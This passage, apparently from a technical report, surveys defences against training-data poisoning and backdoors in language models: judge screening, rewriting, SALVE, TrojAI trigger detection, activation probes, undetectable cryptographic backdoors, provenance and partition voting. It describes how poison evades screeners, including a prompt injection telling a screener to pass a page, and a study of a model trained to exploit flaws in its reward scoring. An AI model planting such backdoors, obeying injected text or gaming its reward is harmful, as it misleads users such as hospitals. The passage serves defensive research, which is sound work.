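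The judge found 4.1% of the poisoned records (its recall), and 1.7% of the records it flagged were poisoned (its precision). Choosing records at random would have given a precision of 1.9%. The best anomaly detector, which learns what normal text looks like and ignores the judge's criteria, reached a recall of 38.8% and a precision of 36.9% when it examined only the answers. The setup somewhat favoured the detector, because the researchers set it to flag 2% of the records, roughly the share that was poisoned.

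The poisoned records contained little for the judge to flag because each was an ordinary exchange about mathematics. The attack depended on what a model would learn from many of them together. Instructing a judge to look for unsafe or irrelevant content does not help if each record is safe and relevant.

### Subliminal learning

*Phantom Transfer* builds on subliminal learning, the effect through which lists of numbers containing no German passed on a preference for German. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) describes the original experiments by Cloud and colleagues (2025). In these, a "teacher" model that preferred a particular animal continued lists of numbers. When the researchers fine-tuned a second copy of the model, the "student", on these lists, it came to prefer the same animal. Language models that read the lists could not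 identify the animal.

Cloud and colleagues proved that this is to be expected when the teacher is a fine-tuned version of the student. A simplified argument shows why:

- The student starts with parameters θ₀, and the teacher has θ₀ + δ, where δ is the small change that produced its preference.
- On any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about Jδ. The matrix J describes how the output on that input responds to each parameter.
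- One step of training the student to match the teacher, with squared error as the loss, changes the student's parameters by ηJᵀJδ, where η is the size of the step.
- The part of this change that points in the direction of δ is proportional to ‖Jδ‖², which cannot be negative.

Each step therefore either moves the student towards the teacher or has no effect in that direction, whatever the input is about. Imitating the teacher's numbers also brings the student closer to the teacher's preference for cats. The argument fails if the student starts from a different model, because J and δ then describe unrelated sets of parameters.

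#### A preference that comes from an instruction

The argument does not cover a teacher that merely follows an instruction such as "You love cats". This teacher has the same parameters as the student, so δ is zero. Hu and colleagues show that its answers nevertheless identify the instruction. Let s* be the instruction that produced the data and s any other candidate. If the original model tries to predict the data while following s, its expected loss is:

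L(s) = H + D(s*, s)

H is the unavoidable randomness in the teacher's answers. D measures how much the answer probabilities under s differ from those under s*, and is zero only if they are the same. Under mild conditions, no other instruction predicts the data as well as the true one.

The information is spread too thinly for anyone to find it by reading single records. Suppose the preference raises the share of sevens among the teacher's digits from 10% to 11%. A list of ten three-digit numbers then contains 3.3 sevens on average instead of 3, which nobody would notice. In 10,000 such lists, the number of sevens rises from 30,000 to 33,000, an increase of about 18 standard errors, which is too large to attribute to chance. But a defender would have to think of counting sevens and know how many an unbiased model produces.

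Researchers disagree about how students absorb such signals. Schrodi and colleagues (2026) trace the effect to a few tokens where teachers with different preferences would diverge. Blank and colleagues (2026) argue that the student learns a steering vector, a direction in its internal states that shifts its behaviour. Nief and colleagues (2026) find that the effect disappears if the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation, changes between training and testing. They suggest that training stores the preference in the parts of the text that all conversations share.

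None of these accounts fully explains *Phantom Transfer*, which also works between unrelated models. Draganov and colleagues suspect that all language models learn similar associations between subjects and writing styles during pretraining. They also tried to reproduce the attack by adding a steering vector to the teacher. The resulting texts openly praised the subject, yet in most cases fewer than 20% of the students' answers named it or something similar, which the researchers call confusing. This result makes it less likely that a single explanation covers both the original effect and *Phantom Transfer*, but it doesn't refute the steering-vector account of the original effect, because the teacher and students here were different models.

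### Rewriting every record

If a judge model cannot find the poisoned records, a developer might have another model rewrite every record. This may remove subtle patterns in the original wording even if the rewriting model does not recognise them.

Draganov and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and its smaller version, GPT-4.1 Mini, on data that GPT-5.1-mini had rewritten. They then asked each model 50 variants of a question about its favourites. The table shows the share of answers that named the attacker's subject. For comparison, it includes models trained on the data with a random tenth removed.

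| Model and subject | Random removal | Informed judge | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1, Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1, Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1, United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% |
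| Average | 58% | 51% | 36% |

With only 50 questions, differences of less than about 20 percentage points may be due to chance, including the apparent rise in the last case. The researchers call the reductions marginal. That is fair for the judge but understates the effect of rewriting, which cut the average by more than a third, to 36%. Rewriting was still not a reliable defence, because models trained on clean answers had rates near zero.

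Another weakness of rewriting is that it can preserve poison that makes an explicit claim. When Graf and colleagues had web pages rephrased, about two thirds of the planted claims survived, but almost none of the nonsense did. Where the poison paired harmful answers with a trigger, rephrasing removed most of the triggers but left the harmful content in 70.0% of the documents.

To get the same number of poisoned documents through rewriting, an attacker would have to plant about 83 times as many if they contained nonsense, but only one and a half times as many if they contained fluent claims. This is because rewriting is meant to change the wording and keep the meaning. A more faithful rewriting model may preserve a false warfarin dose even more reliably. The developer could also instruct the model to correct errors, but it would then have to recognise them, as a judge must.

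Rewriting also costs more than screening, because the model must write as much text as it reads. If written tokens cost four times as much as read ones, rewriting the example corpus costs about $130,000 instead of $26,000. More importantly, every record in the new corpus comes from the same model. If that model has a hidden preference, the developer has poisoned the entire data set, which an outside attacker could rarely do.

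### Judging data by what it teaches

Newer methods try to predict what a model will learn from a data set instead of asking whether its records look suspicious. Hu and colleagues search for the instruction that would make an ordinary model behave as if it had been trained on the data. Their method, SALVE, has three steps:

1. Replace the model's system prompt with 128 adjustable lists of numbers, and tune these until the otherwise unchanged model predicts the data as well as possible.
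2. Ask the model to repeat its system prompt, so that it translates the numbers into words.
3. Build up this text sentence by sentence, generating many candidates and keeping those that best help the model predict the data.

The researchers tested SALVE on four sets of 10,000 number lists from teacher models with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls. It named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. From the cat data, it recovered an instruction that mentioned "a profound love for cats" without being told what to look for. Another method had a language model read examples and propose instructions, each of which received a score, but it did not name the animal in any of 20 runs. SALVE also used a language model, but it worked from the data's effect on that model rather than from a reading of the text.

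SALVE still worked when the researchers diluted the lists with unrelated numbers, as long as the mixture changed the behaviour of a model trained on it. They also tested it on human-readable data, using 25,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers selected from 740,000 real pairs because together they favoured flattery or malice. For almost every model they examined, at least one of three runs produced an instruction that clearly hinted at the hidden trait. On randomly selected pairs, SALVE almost always returned something generic, which suggests that it raises few false alarms on clean data sets.

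A single instruction can describe only a data set's most prominent effects. When the researchers created the teacher's preference with a steering vector instead of an instruction, SALVE named the animal much less often. In about a third of those runs, SALVE's candidates included a text that named the animal, but it selected another that fitted the data better. In a mixed corpus, the best-fitting instruction would probably describe the general style and omit a false dose that appeared in 250 documents. SALVE also does not show which records are responsible for the effects it identifies.

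#### Comparing preferred and rejected answers

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, look inside the model for concepts that training will reinforce. They use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal states down into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. For each pair of answers in a preference data set, they measure which features are more active in the preferred answer than in the rejected one. They then compare groups of similar pairs with the rest of the data:

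Δ = average difference inside the group − average difference outside it

A large positive Δ predicts that training will strengthen the concept in that kind of conversation. Bhalla and colleagues tested such predictions by training a model on Dolci, a widely used open data set. The predictions explained about 90% of the variation in how much the model's behaviour changed for broad groups of concepts, and 58% for behaviours tied to particular kinds of prompts.

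The method uncovered an accidental problem in Dolci. Some of the preferred answers complied with unsafe requests, and the trained model scored lower on safety than before. A defender could look for malicious changes in the same way, but the study does not measure recall or false positives for hidden poison. Its experiments with planted traits, such as a tendency to mention goblins, tested whether the researchers could suppress a trait they already knew about.

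The preference format also makes the task easier, because every preferred answer comes with a rejected one for comparison, while web pages have no such counterparts. Rare behaviours remain hard to detect even in preference data, where the groups the method identifies often contain only about 0.1% of the examples. Examples from a targeted attack on a rare medical decision would probably be rarer still.

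#### Poison that is easier to learn

A simpler approach measures how well a language model predicts each record, on the assumption that poisoned records are unusual. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tests this assumption on poisoned examples for three benchmarks. At a false-positive rate of less than 5%, a filter that flagged text GPT-2 predicted poorly caught 2.8% of the poison in one data set and none in the other two. The poisoned text was easier to predict than the clean text. In a collection of tweets, the median perplexity was 59 for the poisoned examples and 233 for the clean ones.

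The difference was even clearer after the researchers fine-tuned a model on the poisoned data for two rounds. In two of the three data sets, nearly every poisoned example then had a lower loss than every clean one. A filter that removed high-loss records would therefore have missed all the poison, while removing low-loss records would have caught nearly all of it.

Low loss is still not a dependable warning sign. The researchers compared equal numbers of poisoned and clean examples, but a large corpus contains many harmless texts that are easy to learn, such as standard legal notices. An attacker who expected a low-loss filter could also make the poison less regular. Even so, the result shows that a detector with zero recall may be measuring a useful signal but flagging examples at the wrong end of the scale.

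#### Training a trial model

The most direct way to find out how data affects a model is to train one on it and test the result, but the tests have to cover the affected behaviour. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) describes fine-tuning data that looked harmless but planted social stereotypes. Scores on science, mathematics and programming tests typically changed by no more than 0.1 points. In one experiment, however, the share of open-ended answers that GPT-4o judged to be biased rose from 18.8% to about 80% after training on data that linked poverty with laziness. A benefits office that tested such a system only on general ability would have missed the bias.

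A trial model can also appear clean because its training set is incomplete. A model trained on Clarke and colleagues' number lists gave no German answers until the team added clean lists without the trigger. SALVE might reveal such poison earlier, because it could identify the animal even in data sets that had not changed the behaviour of a model trained on them. But the SALVE experiments involved preferences without triggers, so this is a conjecture.

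### When the screener itself fails

A screener is a trained model too, and anyone who can poison a language model may be able to poison the screener. A poisoned screener might pass every document that contains a certain phrase. If a developer uses last year's model to screen data for this year's, a backdoor in the old model could let through poisoned data that creates a backdoor in the new one. A screener can also fail without a backdoor. If most web pages about a rare drug interaction contain the same planted error, a screener that learned about the interaction from those pages would accept the error and might flag the correct pages.

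The screener must also read text an attacker wrote. A planted page can include a prompt injection that instructs the screener to classify the page as harmless. A developer can try to train the screener to treat such instructions as suspicious, and can regularly add known poisoned records to the data it screens to see whether it flags them. These tests measure recall only for the kinds of poison the developer has thought of.

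Using several screeners seems an obvious remedy, but its value depends on whether they miss the same records. Suppose two screeners each have a recall of 90%, and the developer removes everything that either one flags. If their misses are independent, only 10% of 10% of the poison gets through, so their combined recall is 99%. If they miss exactly the same records, it stays at 90%. With m for the share that each screener misses and ρ for the correlation between their misses, the general formula is:

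combined recall = 1 − [m² + ρm(1 − m)]

| Correlation between misses | Combined recall | Documents the attacker must place for 250 to survive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 25,000 |
| 0.1 | 98.1% | 13,000 |
| 0.5 | 94.5% | 4,500 |
| 1 | 90% | 2,500 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly halves the number of documents the attacker must place. If no screener can recognise 5% of the poisoned records, combined recall cannot exceed 95%, however many screeners are added. Language models are likely to miss the same records, because developers train them on much of the same web text and sometimes on each other's answers.

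Removing everything that either screener flags also increases the number of false alarms. A developer could instead remove only what both flag. If their errors were independent and each had a false-positive rate of 1%, both would flag about 26,000 clean documents in the example corpus, compared with 2.6 million for one screener alone, but they would both flag only 81% of the poisoned documents. The reduction in false alarms is smaller if both models tend to flag the same unusual but genuine texts.

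An attacker can search for records that several screeners miss. The table assumes that the attacker plants documents without knowing which will pass, but anyone with access to the same models can test drafts in private. If one draft in 100 passes both screeners, 25,000 drafts yield the 250 that the attacker needs. Having both screeners read drafts of 1,000 tokens each costs about $5 at 10 cents per million tokens, and the attacker then has to place 250 documents instead of 25,000. Such refinement hardly helped against the quality filters that Graf and colleagues tested, but a judge, unlike those filters, can assess the planted passage itself.

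The data set in *Phantom Transfer* was selected this way, since GPT-5.1-mini had approved every answer before it acted as the defender's judge. A screener that the attacker cannot consult would remain more effective. If its recall is 90% and its misses are independent of those of the public models, it will still flag about 225 of the 250 documents that the attacker chose because they passed every other check.

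## Inspecting the trained model instead of the data

Poisoned documents that get past screening can do harm only by changing the model, so a defender can examine the model instead, which is a single object however large the corpus was. A hospital that buys a finished model has little choice but to do this, because it never sees the training data. A model audit can also find a backdoor that a dishonest supplier wrote directly into the parameters, which no search of the data would reveal.

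Inspecting the trained model is difficult because the auditor does not know the trigger. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 words and the auditor can test 1,000 prompts a second. Trying every one-word trigger would take 50 seconds, every two-word trigger 29 days, and every three-word trigger about 4,000 years. The auditor would also have to recognise the attacker's answer, which is easy if the model switches to German but hard if it recommends a plausible but wrong dose.

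### Reconstructing a trigger

An auditor who has the parameters can calculate how each small change to an input would affect the output, and can use this to search for a trigger instead of trying every possibility. Neural Cleanse, an early method for image classifiers, looks for a patch that makes the model give the same label to many different images. It alters each image x as follows:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p

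Here p is a pattern, and the mask m has a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel, which determines how much of the pattern replaces the original. For each label in turn, the method adjusts m and p to minimise

average loss(x′, label) + λ|m|

The first term is small if the altered images get the chosen label, and the second penalises large masks. A large enough patch can force any label, for example by covering the picture with a bird to get the label "bird", but a planted trigger needs to change far fewer pixels. If nine labels each require changes to about 200 pixels and the tenth requires only 12, the tenth is probably the target of a backdoor.

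The reconstructed trigger need not match the original exactly. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger also set off backdoors in language models. But searching for triggers is harder in text than in images, because a word, unlike a pixel value, cannot be changed by a small amount, and a language model has no short list of labels to test.

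### Results from the TrojAI programme

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, began a long series of tests of such methods in 2020. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report that the organisers built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The models ranged from tiny networks to language models with 9 billion parameters. Research teams submitted detectors, which had to work without internet access or human help when a government laboratory ran them on models hidden from the teams.

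The main score was the AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The following results come from detectors based on trigger reconstruction:

| Task of the models | Date of the round | Hidden test models | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 |
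| Image classification | February 2021 | 288 | 0.93 |
| Judging the sentiment of a text | March 2021 | 504 | 0.95 |
| Answering questions | September 2021 | 360 | 0.92 |
| Finding objects in images | August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 |
| Recognising malicious network traffic | February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 |
| General language models | April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 |

These figures somewhat overstate how well the approach works, because the report lists reconstruction results mainly for rounds where it worked acceptably. In the image round of February 2021, another team's reconstruction method reached only 0.61. Teams also had to retune their detectors for each round, and many detectors were very sensitive to how the organisers had trained the models.

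The other main approach, weight analysis, looks for statistical oddities in the parameters without running the model. It is fast and works well on small models when clean ones are available for comparison, but a backdoor's effect on the statistics becomes insignificant in large models.

The base-rate problem applies to models as well as documents. If one downloadable model in 1,000 had a backdoor, only about 2% of the alarms from a detector with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would be correct. Reese and colleagues found that false alarms were a persistent problem, partly because clean models learn shortcuts that act like triggers.

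#### Searching for the attacker's answer

The perfect score for language models came partly from BAIT, a method that looks for the attacker's answer instead of the trigger. It assumes that the backdoor produces a fixed sentence. Training teaches the model to write this sentence after the trigger, but also to follow each of its words with the next. The beginning of the sentence can therefore bring out the rest even without the trigger. BAIT proceeds in four steps:

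1. Take a set of ordinary prompts and add the same first word to the model's answer to each.
2. Find the next word that the model considers most likely on average across the prompts, and add it too.
3. Continue until there is a whole sentence, keeping several candidates at each step in case the average is misleading.
4. Repeat this for every possible first word, and raise an alarm if the model continues one of the sentences with high probability whatever the prompt.

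BAIT searches for the planted answer, starting from tens of thousands of possible first words, which is far fewer than the trillions of possible triggers. In a test on 125 language models, it had an average AUC of 0.98, while trigger searches adapted from other work averaged 0.61. However, the planted answers were all fixed sentences or commands, and a backdoor that doubles whatever dose a patient needs has no fixed sentence to find.

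The perfect score is also weak evidence, because the hidden test set had only 12 models. If six of them had backdoors, a detector that catches 61% of backdoored models on average would still have a 5% chance of catching all six.

The organisers then tried the four top-scoring detectors on language models whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time. Some detectors did much worse, and the worst fell to roughly the level of guessing. In an earlier round with smaller question-answering models, weaker backdoors had lowered the typical detector's AUC by less than 0.05, so they do not always make detection much harder. An attacker who can try the trigger repeatedly may accept a lower attack success rate to reduce the risk of detection.

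### Reading the model's internal states

An auditor can examine the model's activations, the numbers it calculates between reading a prompt and writing its answer, instead of searching for the trigger or the answer. The simplest tool for this is a linear probe. The auditor averages the activations for prompts that set off the backdoor and subtracts the average for all other prompts to get a direction v. A new prompt with activations h gets the score v · h, which is high if its activations resemble those of the triggered prompts.

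The TrojAI evaluators tested probes on backdoors in 40 language models and reached an average AUC of 0.935 at the most informative layer. The AUC was 0.998 when training had placed the attacker's sentence directly after the trigger, but fell to 0.865 when the sentence could appear anywhere later in the text. The signal was usually present by the fourth of 32 layers, well before the model produced the answer.

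*LLM Forensics* (2026) reports similar success with sparse autoencoders on models that switched to French or German after a trigger. The features that responded to the trigger did not necessarily control the switch, so disabling a feature that activates on triggered prompts may leave the backdoor working. A more basic limitation of both experiments is that the researchers already had triggered prompts. A hospital could build a probe after an incident to watch for further attempts, but could not use it to discover an unknown trigger.

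#### Comparing two models

An auditor without examples can compare the model before and after fine-tuning. The auditor runs both versions on the same text x and subtracts their activations, d(x) = h_after(x) − h_before(x), to see what fine-tuning changed. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder et al., 2025) argues that training on a narrow subject leaves a mark that an auditor can read in this difference. But if 20 poisoned records are mixed with 9,980 ordinary ones, most of the difference may come from the ordinary records.

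The comparison also requires the earlier version, which a buyer may not have. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, make a substitute:

1. Take a public model that is assumed to be clean.
2. Fine-tune it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations match those of the suspect model as closely as possible.
3. Give both models a wider collection of prompts and measure the remaining difference for each.
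4. Read the prompts with the largest differences and look for a common theme.

The substitute learns to imitate the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not the backdoor, because the ordinary prompts do not contain the trigger. The differences should therefore be largest for triggered prompts. An auditor who does not know the trigger has to hope that they are also large for related prompts. The table shows how far the average difference exceeded that of ordinary prompts, in standard deviations:

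| Planted behaviour | Prompts with the trigger | Related prompts without it |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous answers if the prompt is framed by lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | 205 | 33 |
| A Voldemort quotation in reply to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 204 | 3.7 |
| A hostile phrase after a marker for deployment | 15 | 6.1 |
| Sexist replies to racist prompts | 10 | 0.5 |
| Romantic replies to people in distress | 7.7 | 0.9 |

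The signal on related prompts was strong in the first case but barely noticeable in the last two. Across eight backdoors, the method still ranked relevant subjects higher than chance would. It scored between 0.40 and 0.91, where 1 is the ideal order and random orders averaged between 0.17 and 0.31.

A language model that had no information about the backdoors wrote the 518 groups of prompts in the test collection. But the researchers themselves specified a few groups close to the triggers, arguing that any large collection would include such subjects. That assumption is more plausible for Harry Potter than for an odd phrase in a referral letter. In the four backdoors the researchers trained themselves, triggered examples made up about 5% of the data, far more than an outsider could place in a web corpus. The ranking also has a top ten when the model is clean, so someone still has to judge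 whether those prompts indicate an attack.

Haselhorst and colleagues also considered an attacker who trains the suspect model to keep its activations close to those of the public model. They report that this attacker could not hide the signal without weakening the backdoor. An attacker who can only place documents on the web could not try this, because it requires control of the training procedure.

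Another scanner, Trigger in the Haystack (Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), tries to make a model repeat poisoned examples it has memorised. Like activation matching, it needs no advance knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour, but it depends on the model having memorised the poison. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this approach on a backdoor they had trained themselves and found only weak evidence of memorisation.

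### Questioning the model

An auditor can also question a model and follow up on odd answers. Marks and colleagues tested how well this works in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to exploit flaws in the scoring system used for its training, then asked four teams to find this hidden objective. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed.

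The result suggests that access matters a great deal, but the successful teams could also search the training data, so it does not show that the parameters alone would have been enough. The hidden aim also influenced ordinary answers, which gave the teams clues that a backdoor would not. Haselhorst and colleagues describe such audits as feasible but labour-intensive.

Auditing agents reduce the labour. Petri, a tool that the AI developer Anthropic released in 2025, uses one language model to invent situations and hold long conversations with the model under test, and another to score the transcripts. This lets an auditor explore many more situations than a human team could, but somebody still has to suggest what to look for. Like a test on random referral letters, these conversations will probably miss a rare trigger. Questioning works better for finding a changed preference that shows in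 many answers, as it did with the models trained on hidden-preference data.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

These methods might improve, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors will remain out of reach. They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from a clean one. More precisely, for every test A that runs in a feasible time,

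|P(A flags the backdoored model) − P(A flags a clean model)|

is negligibly small. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions, which say that certain calculations are infeasible without a secret key.

Their first construction uses digital signatures, like those that could protect hospital scans. The attacker adds a signature checker to an ordinary model. If the input contains a valid signature, hidden in small details, the model gives the attacker's answer, and otherwise it gives its normal one. The attacker can sign any input with the secret key. An auditor who can only submit inputs would have to forge a signature to trigger the attacker's answer. If this means guessing one of 2¹²⁸ possible values, an auditor making a billion guesses a second for a billion years would have less than a one in ten trillion chance of succeeding.

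An auditor who can read the parameters might notice the added checker. The second construction is undetectable even to someone who examines the architecture, the parameters and the training data, but the researchers proved this only for certain kinds of model. These models first combine the inputs in many random ways and then learn how much weight to give each combination. The attacker uses the prescribed data and training algorithm but tampers with the random numbers, so the data contains no poison to find.

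In both constructions, the attacker trains the model or modifies it afterwards. This is a realistic danger for a hospital that buys a model from an unknown supplier, but someone who plants web pages has much less control over the model.

#### What poisoned data alone cannot hide

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a limit on what the weaker attacker can do. The result covers backdoors in which only the labels of the training examples, meaning the answers attached to them, tell the model which inputs count as triggers. The argument has three steps:

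1. To install the backdoor, training must learn the trigger rule from the labelled examples well enough to apply it to new inputs.
2. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training procedure and obtain a model that recognises triggers just as well.
3. If a trigger rule is too hard for the defender to learn from examples, it is also too hard for the attacker's training run.

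Kaneko tested this with four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and triggers of 16 numbers. In the easy version, the secret was which of the 16 positions had to hold a large number. After 10,000 triggered examples, the attacked models separated triggers from other inputs with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85–93%. In the hard version, the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. Neither set of models did better than guessing, although the attacked models had memorised many of their training examples.

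The result rules out a cryptographic lock on such backdoors, but it does not show an auditor how to find them, because the proof assumes the defender already has representative triggered examples. Kaneko tried to obtain such examples with a trigger-reconstruction tool. This worked when up to eight separate phrases had to occur together, though it often needed more examples. With ten phrases, most attempts did not succeed within the limit of 10,000 examples. Kaneko also supplied the tool with the response the attacker wanted, which a real auditor would not know.

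The theorem does not cover attackers who design the poisoned inputs themselves around a secret. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has achieved cryptographic strength this way, but the proof does not rule one out.

### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

Even an undetectable backdoor may be removable, because a defender can change how a model processes every input without knowing whether it has a backdoor. A simple case shows how. Suppose the correct rule is linear, f(x) = w · x, and all numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. A user who suspects that x contains a trigger can draw a random input r, ask the model about x + r and r, and subtract the answers:

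f(x + r) − f(r) = w · x + w · r − w · r = f(x)

The user gets the right answer without giving x to the model. Because r is random, x + r is random too, and the attacker cannot steer it towards a trigger. If the model is wrong on one input in a million, the result is wrong for at most two draws of r in a million, whichever x the attacker chose.

This works only because the correct rule has a known structure. It would not work for advice based on a referral letter, because nobody can add a random number to the letter and subtract its effect from the advice. Kaneko cites a 2025 defence by Goldwasser and others that removes backdoors without detecting them, and considers this the natural response when no representative triggers are available.

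Results for real language models are much less complete. TrojAI added rounds in which teams tried to repair models, and scored each repair by multiplying the proportional drop in the attack success rate by the proportion of general ability that remained. A score of 1 would mean complete removal with no loss of general ability. The best entry on the language-model leaderboard that Reese and colleagues reproduce scored 0.52. They conclude that complete removal is still unsolved, and point out that repairing a model that was already clean can only make it worse.

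### What a clean audit justifies

A hospital whose audit finds nothing has learned something, but how much depends on the audit's recall for the attack in question. Let p be the probability of a backdoor before the audit, R the recall and F the false-positive rate. After a clean result, the probability is

p(1 − R) / [p(1 − R) + (1 − p)(1 − F)]

Suppose the hospital thought there was a 5% chance of a backdoor, and the audit has a false-positive rate of 5%:

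| Recall for this kind of backdoor | Probability of a backdoor after a clean audit |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 2.7% |
| 10% | 4.7% |
| 5% | 5.0% |

The first row might describe a backdoor in which a fixed phrase triggers a fixed sentence. For a cryptographic backdoor, recall is no higher than the false-positive rate, so a clean result leaves the probability of a backdoor unchanged, as in the last row. The hospital cannot control which row applies, because the attacker chooses the kind of backdoor and can test it against published audit methods before planting it.

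A search for triggers may also miss poisoning that does not use one. The forged records that raised the dose by 1 mg for very old patients with kidney disease left no trigger to reconstruct, so the hospital would still need to test the model on that subgroup using independent cases.

The result applies only to the version the auditor examined. Clean fine-tuning can activate a backdoor that had no visible effect after pretraining, so the hospital has to audit the final model and repeat the audit after each update. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, adds that testing a model in a chat window cannot certify its behaviour inside other software, where tools, stored memories and retrieved documents can supply the trigger. The auditor would therefore have to test the dose system together with the guidelines it retrieves and the patient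 records it reads, which someone can change after the audit.

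## Defences that work without finding the poison

A hospital can limit the harm from poisoned records without knowing which ones they are. It can control who adds or changes data, train its models so that a few records cannot change an answer, and organise its decisions so that one wrong answer does little damage.

### Records of where data came from

Provenance controls rely on cryptographic hashes, which are short codes that software calculates from files. Changing a single character in a file changes its hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash. A digital signature combines the hash with a secret key, so it also identifies who approved the file.

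*AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency, CISA (the US cybersecurity agency), the FBI and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends both. Organisations should sign the original data, and anyone who changes it should sign the new version. A ledger that accepts new entries but no edits should record the data's history. If the database fails its check before a training run, the developer should stop and audit it. This would expose an intruder who changed doses in the hospital's stored cases.

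Hashes also block the attack through expired web addresses. If the people who compile a list of addresses publish the hash of each file, developers can discard any download that no longer matches. The guidance estimates that an attacker could buy enough expired domains for about $1,000, and in some cases for $60, so this check is worthwhile. It also discards some harmless files, because a site owner who resizes a picture changes its hash.

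For Wikipedia, the guidance suggests saving pages in random order, or freezing edits until volunteers have reviewed them. If volunteers eventually remove nine in ten false edits, an attacker who edits just before a snapshot would get nearly all of the false edits into it, but only one in ten would survive a long enough freeze. Even according to the guidance, this depends on reviewers being able to recognise a malicious edit. They could miss a slightly wrong dose in an article on a rare drug, however long the freeze.

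#### Origin is not truth

A valid signature proves that someone with the key approved exactly this content, but not that the content is true. A contractor can sign false doses, an honest nurse can sign a typing mistake, and a thief can sign anything with a stolen key. The NSA guidance likewise states that content credentials, which are signed notes on a media file's origin and edits, do not establish whether the content is "true".

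Knowing where each record came from still makes false data easier to notice and contain. Suppose the hospital's 10,000 real records come from 50 clinics, 200 from each, and one dishonest clinic adds the 100 forged doses of 15 mg. The average over the whole file rises by 0.05 mg, or 2.5 standard errors. The dishonest clinic's average rises from 10 to 11.7 mg, or 14 standard errors. Once the hospital distrusts the clinic, it can use the ledger to identify which records to remove before retraining.

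The hospital can also limit how many records any one source contributes, even if it suspects nobody. Suppose each clinic has eight patients in the subgroup with kidney disease, and the hospital accepts at most ten such records per clinic. A clinic that submits only forged records can place ten among 392 genuine ones from the other clinics, which raises the recommended dose to 10.1 mg instead of 11 mg. But a specialist clinic with 100 genuine patients could contribute only ten of their records.

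Such limits are weaker on the open web, where one person can own many sources. If each site can contribute at most ten documents, an attacker who needs 250 documents needs 25 sites, and the Pravda network has about 150. The limit has no effect on an attacker who posts comments on other people's pages, using a different legitimate site each time.

The guidance acknowledges that web crawls have no trusted curator and no original version to hash. It suggests relying on agreement, for example by accepting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. But 150 sites may agree because they copied one another, and a correct fact about a rare disease may appear on only two. The guidance advises organisations without the resources to check web-crawled data not to use it for now. Few developers of language models could follow that advice, because nearly all of a corpus like Dolma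 3 comes from web crawls.

Another recommendation is to add clean data until it outnumbers the poison. This can dilute false advice on cases that the clean data also covers, but it often does little against backdoors and can even strengthen them.

### Partition and vote

Developers can also limit how many models a poisoned record reaches. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, describe a method with three steps:

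1. Calculate a number from each record's content and use it to assign the record to one of k groups.
2. Train a separate model on each group.
3. Give every new case to all k models and return the most common answer.

A record's group depends only on the record itself, so adding or deleting a record changes one group and at most one vote. Each answer can therefore have a certificate, which is a number of such changes proven not to overturn it.

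Suppose 50 models assess whether a patient needs a lower dose, and 35 answer yes and 15 no. In the worst case, each planted record turns a yes into a no and reduces the lead of 20 by two. After nine planted records the vote is 26 to 24, and the answer stands. After ten it is 25 to 25, and the outcome depends on the rule for ties. In general:

tolerated changes = (n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2, rounded down

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of votes for the leading answer and the runner-up, and t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise. Altering an existing record counts as two changes, a deletion and an addition, so a certificate for nine changes covers only four alterations. The hospital does not need clean data to calculate the certificate. If the data already contains up to nine planted records, the models would have given the same answer without them.

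#### The price of a larger certificate

An answer is guaranteed against 250 planted documents only if it leads by more than 500 votes. That takes more than 500 separately trained models even if they all agree, and 1,253 if 70% of them do. Each document still goes to only one model, so training time is a smaller obstacle than the lack of data for each model. Dividing the example corpus of 260 billion tokens among 1,253 models leaves each with about 207 million tokens, which at 20 tokens per parameter suits a model with 10 million parameters. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens would support models with 600 million parameters. The number of models needed does not depend on the size of the corpus, so a larger corpus helps the defender here by giving each model more data.

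Levine and Feizi measured the trade-off on images. The last column shows how many training images could be added or deleted with the vote still certifiably right on half of the test images.

| Data set | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
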